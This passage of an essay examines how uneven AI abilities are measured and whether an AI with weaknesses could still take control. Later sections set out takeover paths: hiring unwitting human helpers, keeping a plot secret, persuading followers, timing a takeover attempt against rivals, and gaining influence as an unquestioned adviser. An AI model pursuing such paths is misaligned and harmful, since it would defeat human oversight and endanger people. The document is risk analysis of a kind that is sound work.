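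| Freelance projects | 41.3 | 17.9 | 20.8 |

These scores don't show where Fable 5.2 is furthest ahead of people. An office worker might also score 89 percent at operating a computer, but probably no one person could score 74 percent on expert questions from dozens of fields.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a common scale. For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation:

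distance = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A distance of 1 means the model beats the average person by one standard deviation, and a negative distance means it does worse than average. Any distance above 3 counts as 3, and any below −3 counts as −3. Without this *clipping*, a single extreme result could outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do might produce an infinite distance. The list of distances is called the *jaggedness profile*.

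The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the spread of those distances, measured by their own standard deviation. With *N* tasks, distances *z*ᵢ and an average distance *z̄*, it is

*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² )

The score runs from 0, for a model equally far from the human level on every task, to 3. The method accounts for people's own unevenness by comparing the model with typical human performance on each task, so a model that is good and bad at the same things as people counts as smooth.

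Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests: AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its distance | Gemini 3 Pro | Its distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
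| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's distance in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. Its two distances average 0.49, and each lies 1.50 from that average, so *J* is 1.50. With two tasks, *J* is always half the difference between the distances. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven, mainly because it improved so much at the puzzles.

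But the maths contest has a top score of 15, so no model can get a distance above (15 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 2.50. On the puzzles, the highest possible distance is 1.57. Some of the apparent smoothing comes from the maths score having little room left to rise while the puzzle score had plenty.

The two human groups also differ. The people who sit AIME have already done well in earlier contests, so their average is far above the average adult's. If a comparison with ordinary adults raised both maths distances to the limit of 3, the indices would be 2.01 and 1.26. Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and discuss the choice between average and expert baselines, but that choice affects the indices.

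Two limits of the index matter more for questions of dominance. One is clipping, which hides the size of a lead. If an ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above average, or several million adults worldwide. A model at that level and a model that can do what no human has ever done would both get a 3. In the invented example of species A and B, a planning score of 20 lets A prevail at a conversion rate that would be hopeless with a score of 10, but a clipped scale might give both versions of A the same score.

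The index also doesn't show which abilities a model leads in. A model 3 standard deviations above average at hacking and 1 below at scanning poems has an index of 2, and so does a model with those distances swapped. Only the first leads on a dimension that could plausibly be decisive. The profile shows this difference, but the index doesn't, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. The index doesn't measure overall ability either, since a model 2 standard deviations worse than people at everything would get the same 0 as one that was 2 better.

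### Why the unevenness may last

Toner gave her talk in the autumn of 2025, but most of her reasons fit the results of 2026 well. One is that some tasks are easier to check than others. Developers train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Metz explains that this works well for mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or a program passes its tests, and less well for creative writing or philosophy. Business strategy is a difficult case because it may take years to find out whether a plan was good. Toner's more everyday example is scheduling a child's summer camps, which has no obvious score to train on even though it doesn't take great intellect. The high scores in mathematics and the poor ones in judging research fit this pattern closely.

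Models also need information in a form they can use. A programmer can give a model a whole code base because it is already text. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages her centre's finances and has to know which of the university's web portals to use, which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception. Almost none of this is written down. A model trained to do that job at Georgetown might have to start again at another university. Mollick ran into a similar limit when he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before the business began trading, partly because he didn't know how the model would handle the many tasks involved in sales and marketing.

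Everyone in a research laboratory wants the model they use to succeed, but people will try to trick a model that deals with the public or is used by an army, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. A model could therefore perform very well in one setting and be unsafe to use in another, even for the same task.

Finally, Toner doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on tinkering could match an experienced colleague's advice on physical work, even though giving that advice over a video call would count as purely mental work. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts, finds that they don't quite fit and tries again, and one of his instruments had a takeaway container taped to it. A reader who taught an electronics laboratory course over video during the pandemic found it nearly impossible.

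Kan and colleagues add a commercial reason. They expect AI's effects to become more concentrated in a few valuable fields because many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. This is more about where people use the models than what the models can do, but developers have less reason to fix weaknesses that few customers will pay to remove.

### Why the gaps may close

The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". One closed within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. People could solve every game, but no leading model scored even 1 percent, according to R&D World. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed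 fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

The two setups differed mostly in memory. In the standard one, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. In the other, the software preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. This better memory aid added 37 points without any change to the model, which suggests that some apparent weaknesses come from missing tools.

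However, a game has a clear success condition, so this result fits Toner's first reason and the opposing view equally well. The rise in freelance scores from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is better evidence against her view, because somebody has to judge an animation or a floor plan by eye.

The most ambitious argument that AI's abilities will even out is that AI will automate AI research, and can then study whatever it is bad at and train itself to improve. Toner says this view may be right. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but include a version of this view among the alternatives to their own.

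How far models can automate research depends on whether it needs the abilities they lack. Baig and colleagues point out that a poorly chosen direction can waste a lot of time and resources, and models are bad at choosing. If experiments take few resources, a system could compensate by trying many ideas at random. If one idea in fifty works, a thousand attempts should yield about twenty successes. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that engineering work holds back much of this research, so strong programming could speed it up even if the models had few good ideas. But trying many ideas works only if the system can recognise a success. For tasks with no reliable score, automated researchers would face the same difficulty as the human researchers who train models now.

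Mollick seems to expect further change. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on his post, quotes him as wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last.

A model's abilities could also stay uneven after it has overtaken people in all of them. Toner says her view is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, since abilities can improve at different speeds. Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1 below in judgement, and that it gains 1 a year in mathematics and 0.5 in judgement. After four years it is 6 above average in mathematics and 1 above in judgement, so the gap between the two has grown from 3 to 5. With scores clipped at 3, however, the jaggedness index would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.

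## Whether an AI with weaknesses could still gain control over people

The best AI models of 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they are poor at telling a promising research idea from a dull one. Kaj Sotala argued that an AI could threaten people without beating them at everything, so weaknesses like this should not be taken as comfort. He made the argument in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and in a blog post about it, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*.

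The usual argument is that an AI could become superintelligent and then take over the world. Sotala points out that superintelligence matters here only because people assume it includes every ability that a takeover needs. An AI with just those abilities would be equally dangerous, even if its other limitations made it seem dumb. He calls the necessary abilities crucial capabilities and thinks they could emerge well before superintelligence. A takeover is therefore still possible even though intelligence has many dimensions, because an AI would need to excel only on those that give it power.

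He discusses three candidates, social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others. The skill an AI would need for any of them depends on the defences it faces. Hacking skill that could cripple a country with poorly maintained software might achieve little against well-maintained networks. People can therefore make an AI less dangerous without changing it, by repairing software or preparing vaccines.

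An AI could be dangerous without superhuman intelligence. Sotala notes that someone of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. But this example also suggests a limit to his argument, since such a person is dangerous because of a position that other people gave them.

Sotala distinguishes two levels of advantage an AI could have over people. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is enough to achieve complete world domination. A *major strategic advantage* is enough to threaten a catastrophe, which Sotala defines as serious worldwide harm with ten million deaths or more. An AI that started a deadly epidemic and then broke down for lack of maintenance would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

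The distinction matters for dominance because two of Sotala's three candidates are mainly ways of harming people, and killing people, as with the mammoths, takes much less ability than directing them. Of the three, only social manipulation would let an AI get people to do things. Sotala's argument that an uneven AI could cause a catastrophe is good, but his argument that it could take control is weaker. He adds that a catastrophe could lead to an AI taking control, since it might leave governments less able to cooperate against the next AI.

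### The calculator and the golem

A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it has no power over people because it cannot choose which sum to do, act on the answer or ask anybody for help. In terms of the invented species A and B, its conversion rate is zero, so no amount of skill at arithmetic could make up for its other deficits. Calculating machines have helped people win conflicts without gaining any power themselves. In the Second World War, for example, they gave the Allies an advantage by helping codebreakers read German messages.

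This is a good objection to the idea that any superhuman ability is dangerous, but it applies less well to an AI agent, which can choose its own intermediate steps, write programs, send messages and sometimes spend money. Such an agent can use one ability to gain another, though its weaknesses may still hinder it.

Morris and colleagues think an AI's weaknesses would often keep it from gaining control over people. A very uneven AI may be unable to carry out a plan across several fields without people to fill the gaps in its abilities. They argue that this dependence, and the extra supervision it would probably bring, makes such an AI less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities. In their view, complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, because such acts require reasoning, programming and knowledge of the field together. The researchers would therefore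 monitor a model's general level of ability as well as its strongest skills.

If they are right, speaking of a single crucial capability is misleading. A good message may be enough to persuade one person to do one thing, but keeping a thousand people working towards a goal for two years also requires remembering who knows what, noticing who is becoming suspicious and judging who can do the job. Sotala allows for this, writing that many combinations of abilities could be equally dangerous.

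Morris and colleagues also worry about the opposite case, which they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay figure of Jewish legend that follows orders without understanding them. A system with superhuman skill in programming or science but little common sense might pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) gives the example of an AI that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging the intentions of the person asking. Such weaknesses make accidents and misuse more likely, but they would hinder an AI that was trying to take control.

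### Nine good steps and one bad one

Coey treats a job as a chain of tasks and multiplies the chances of success at each. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an AI has a 99 percent chance of success at each of nine steps and a 20 percent chance at the remaining one. If the steps are independent, the plan's chance of success is 0.99⁹ × 0.2, or about 18 percent.

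| Change to the plan | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percent |
| The nine strong steps become perfect | 20 percent |
| A helper who succeeds 90 percent of the time takes the weak step | 82 percent |
| The AI can try the weak step ten times | 82 percent |
| A second step is as weak as the first, with no helpers | 4 percent |
| Helpers take both weak steps | 75 percent |

Getting even better at its strengths barely raises this AI's chances, while one fairly reliable helper more than quadruples them. The helper doesn't have to be brilliant or know what the other nine steps are.

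Repeated attempts work just as well if failure has no consequences. Coey observes that best performance matters most when one success is enough, as in the search for a proof, and worst performance matters most when one failure could be catastrophic. A takeover attempt could involve both kinds of step. A program can try thousands of passwords on a stolen file without anyone noticing, but a plotter who approaches the wrong official may not get to approach another.

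The AI might also choose a plan that avoids the tasks it does badly. Coey expects businesses to reorganise work into chains of tasks that AI does well, and an AI could build a harmful plan the same way. This weakens the reassurance from Morris and colleagues, because even if most complex plans demand skills that an uneven AI lacks, it needs to find only one that doesn't.

Some weaknesses are harder to work around because they affect every part of a plan. Suppose poor judgement lowers the chance of success to 84 percent at each of the ten steps. The plan then works about 17 percent of the time, about as often as the plan with one bad step. If a helper takes over one step and succeeds 90 percent of the time, the plan's chance of success rises only to 19 percent. Coey makes a related point about messy jobs, which people cannot divide into separate tasks. If every part of a job mixes things an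 AI does well with things it does badly, handing some parts to a helper achieves little.

Being unable to lift boxes is the first sort of weakness, since a warehouse worker can do the lifting. Poor judgement about which projects are worth pursuing is closer to the second, since it would also affect the AI's choice of plan and helpers. On this account, the flaws Epoch AI found in the models' research work are a bigger obstacle to a takeover than the lack of a body.

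Coey still warns against judging an AI's progress by its worst ability. If its abilities are very uneven, its average and its best will be far beyond the human level by the time its worst catches up. A good helper could have made up for the last weakness years earlier, so anyone who waited for it to disappear before worrying would have waited too long.

### Hired hands

Money is the simplest way to get help. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent that hires people can do anything a human body can do, such as driving, carrying and meeting someone in person. It can also use their senses, so it could ask a courier whether the food smells bad before delivery. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that AI would need advanced robots for physical work. For now, a user has to give the agent a payment card or an account on a hiring site.

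One site, RentAHuman, has offered this service since February 2026. The site promises physical labour for AI in its slogan and advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people willing to work. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two of the jobs. Someone in Porto earned 9 euros for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason. A human artist who was trying out the site placed the other listing, which paid someone in Budapest 70 dollars to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that said an AI had hired them.

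The Budapest job seems to be typical. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings and found that 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

But nobody can check those labels, and an earlier study gives a reason to distrust them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 listings visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 300 were labelled "human", but 99 had arrived through channels meant for software. One account had posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which is faster than most people could type them.

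A person can write a short program to post jobs, so a listing that arrives through software may not come from an AI acting on its own. The 33 percent in February and the 9 percent in the later count are therefore both uncertain, and they measure different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) advises against generalising until somebody repeats the February measurements on other sites and at other times. The safest conclusion is that software can already hire people, but people still do most of the hiring on a site built for AI.

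The February listings drew a median of 29 applications each and offered a median of 25 dollars per worker, but the employers had filled fewer than 3 percent of the places. An AI with money would probably have found enough applicants, though it might not have been able to manage them.

A shop in San Francisco gives some idea of how well an AI manages people. The start-up Andon Labs opened Andon Market in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and *World's first AI store manager* says Luna signed the lease, bargained with suppliers and hired people. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs.

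In August, Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that humans reviewed it and carried it out. Such agents also have difficulty acting unless someone prompts them. Luna overcame its weak memory and initiative because the people around it wanted the shop to work.

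People who did not share an AI's aims might still help it if they didn't know what those aims were. Krook points out that a hired person may not know that a task is part of a crime, and the courts might then find nobody to hold responsible. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that seemed to serve several kinds of fraud, and the workers could see only their own task.

A plan gets harder to keep secret as the number of helpers grows. If each helper has a 5 percent chance of working out the plan and reporting it, the chance that none of 20 helpers does so is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. With 100 helpers, it is under 1 percent. But if each task looks so innocent that only one helper in a thousand would report the plan, a plan with 100 helpers stays secret about 90 percent of the time.

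Hiring sites can make discovery more likely. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the February listings and flagged 52, with one false alarm. Such rules catch jobs that look bad on their own. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that a filter also has to recognise combinations of steps that look harmless individually, which is much harder when an employer can spread the steps over several sites.

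Paying people would also give an AI only limited control over them. A courier paid 25 dollars to deliver a parcel has not agreed to obey the customer in other matters, and will stop working when the money runs out. AI Impacts expects an AI's earnings to normally go to its owners, because nobody needs to pay a machine to make it work. Without wages or property, an AI would have to steal money or persuade someone to provide it.

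### Followers

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power by backing ambitious people, since past dictators showed that one person can take over a country. The AI would back several candidates at once and concentrate on those who made progress. A convinced supporter works without pay and may keep going when the task becomes dangerous. The essay replies to a friend's argument that societies are unlike software because people notice strange events and push back.

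The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. If one in a thousand succeeds, an AI that backed a hundred of them would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one succeed. Any of those hundred attempts could also expose the AI, and a person who succeeded might decide that the AI was no longer needed.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can influence people who are already vulnerable. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and the judge later found that this was part of the reason he went ahead. But the idea came from Chail, and the chatbot had no plan of its own. Getting a stable, well-informed person to act against their own interests would be harder.

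One commenter under the essay doubts that AI will soon be far better than people at persuasion. Human ancestors depended on persuading one another, so evolution has had a long time to improve this skill, and presumably people's resistance to it, but it never selected for proving theorems. This may be why AI took a lead in mathematics first. Another commenter thinks an AI could become powerful without being a mastermind, for example as a likeable go-between that several talented people trust. Those people might then do things together that they would never have attempted separately.

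Persuasion also fails more easily when people know what to expect. AI Impacts imagines a future in which AI systems are very persuasive but own no property and have no vote, and most people understand that the systems want power for pointless ends. In that future, this understanding is the main thing that keeps the systems from gaining power, and there is always a risk that somebody will give it to them anyway.

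### Machines that help machines

Robots could eventually do the physical steps for which an AI now needs people, and they would not report a plot or ask for wages. But people would first have to build them in large numbers, and AI models' progress on simulated robot tasks doesn't show that this is close.

A specialist AI that is bad at planning could pass the planning to an existing system that is good at it, as a company divides work among its staff. The blogger titotal expects advanced AI to work roughly this way. A triathlon champion seldom holds the title in swimming, cycling or running alone, and a relay team of three specialists would beat the champion easily. An AI that can do everything may therefore be a manager that assigns work to specialised systems. If the manager were untrustworthy, people could replace it with another and lose very little.

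The record since then only partly supports this, because the general models of 2026 combine many skills in one system. In either case, teams of AI agents could fill gaps for one another, and the important question is whose side they are on. In one of titotal's hopeful scenarios, every hostile AI meets a thousand equally powerful safe ones. That would keep people in control if the thousand really were safe and people used them as guards, but if they were copies of the hostile AI, they would strengthen it.

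Friendly AI systems could also make people more capable. AI Impacts argues that the fair comparison is between an independent AI and people who have the best AI tools. Someone who can multiply in their head has an advantage at the supermarket, but not when buying a house, because anyone then has time to use a calculator. People with good tools may therefore keep up with an independent AI on large, slow decisions but fall behind when events move too fast for them to use those tools.

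### The power supply

Humans found their own food and built their own shelters without help from chimpanzees, and human history would have continued much as before if every chimpanzee had vanished. AI systems, by contrast, rely on people to run the power stations that supply their electricity and the factories that make their chips. They therefore need people's cooperation to use their abilities.

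An AI would also depend on people for its place in society. AI Impacts compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because his society lets him own things, sign contracts and earn money. An AI twice as clever as Bob would at best get a bigger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good, and only if people allowed it to earn and spend.

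These differences considerably weaken the comparison with other animals, but being depended on does not always bring power. Farmers need bees to pollinate fruit trees, and people have lived off cattle for thousands of years, yet neither bees nor cattle have gained any control over people. Unlike cows or search dogs, people can understand that they are needed and threaten to withhold what they supply.

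People could find it hard to cut off a dangerous AI's electricity. The data centres that run it may also serve banks and hospitals, so switching them off would hurt the people who rely on those services. Power-station workers cannot tell what their customers' computers are doing. Someone would have to identify the threat, convince others that it was real and get the operators of many data centres, perhaps in several countries, to act together.

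An AI that could direct people would not need to stop depending on them to gain control. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues this from the example of twentieth-century dictators, who depended completely on their subjects for food and weapons but could still order them to build whatever was required. A commenter asks what a very persuasive AI would do if it could not run civilisation without people. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up robot production and take over once the robots could do the work.

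An AI that got rid of people before machines could do their work would be in trouble almost at once. Electricity would be its main weakness, because most power stations would need fuel and repairs long before it ran short of chips. If a tenth of its chips failed every year and it could not replace them, it would still have about half of them after six and a half years. An AI with long-term aims therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive until machines can replace them. That reason would not restrain an AI with short-term aims, or one that never considers where its electricity comes from.

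### Watching and responding

People can shape and test an AI, as chimpanzees could not do with humans, and much of titotal's wider case against a takeover rests on this. Developers have access to an AI throughout its creation and can delete it at any time until it openly rebels. Even if it does rebel, people can fight without computers or electricity, and they take drastic measures when they feel seriously threatened.

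All complex software has bugs and all people have mental blind spots, so titotal expects any advanced AI to have flaws too. Developers will remove the flaws that matter for its ordinary work and may never notice the rest. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories without playing any worse. Nobody trains an AI to conquer the world, so its hidden flaws would be most likely to appear if it tried.

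The weakness in this reasoning is that companies want AI systems to plan strategy, run large organisations, negotiate and understand computer security. Those abilities are much more relevant to gaining power than skill at chess is to having sound opinions. Training for useful work could remove many of the flaws that would otherwise make a takeover fail.

An AI would also face uncertainty, which more intelligence cannot always remove. It could not work out a stranger's password on the first guess from a record of their conversations, because the record doesn't contain that information. Some physical problems would take more computing than any machine could ever do. An AI whose plan included steps like these would have to experiment, which takes time, produces mistakes and gives people a chance to notice. Unlike the Australian government against the emus, an AI might get only one attempt, because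 people could shut it down if it failed.

An AI with weaknesses might be forced to try to gain control too early. Sotala and titotal both point out that if an AI waits until it is strong, another AI may act first. Suppose its chance of success is 5 percent today and rises by 5 points a year, while each year there is a 30 percent chance that a rival moves first.

| Years of waiting | Chance of success if it acts then | Chance that no rival has acted | Both together |
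|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | 100 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 70 percent | 7.0 percent |
| 2 | 15 percent | 49 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 3 | 20 percent | 34 percent | 6.9 percent |
| 9 | 50 percent | 4 percent | 2.0 percent |

The AI's best choice is to act after two years, although it would then fail 85 percent of the time. This is good news to titotal, because a failed attempt would warn people and lead to tighter security, more research and perhaps a ban. Sotala is less optimistic, because an AI that acted early and lost could still kill a great many people, and several desperate systems might each do major damage before anyone contained them.

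The benefit of a warning also depends on what people do next. Critics of titotal's argument reply that if one AI fails to take over, somebody will build a more capable one. He answers that defences may improve faster than AI does, which would give each new system worse odds than the last. Neither side can show which would improve faster. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Discovering the break-ins gave people a chance to respond, but only after the agents had got in.

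An AI could gain control without trying to seize it. Sotala writes that an AI's owners might set it free or put it in charge of a company for profit, because competitors had done so, for criminal ends, out of moral conviction, because they trusted it, or in desperation when close to death. In his scenario of a gradual takeover, companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems. People know that this is risky, but by then they have built much of their lives around the systems, which are profitable and good at giving them what they want. People and the systems would then depend on each other, and switching the systems off would become more disruptive every year.

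An AI could even gain control while people officially remained in charge. Sotala imagines one that only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by ignoring it. Its weaknesses would hardly matter, because the staff would do whatever it could not. The humans at Andon Market still check what Luna recommends, with good reason, since it forgets its own rules. After ten years of correct recommendations, somebody would probably still sign each dismissal, but might do so without reading it.
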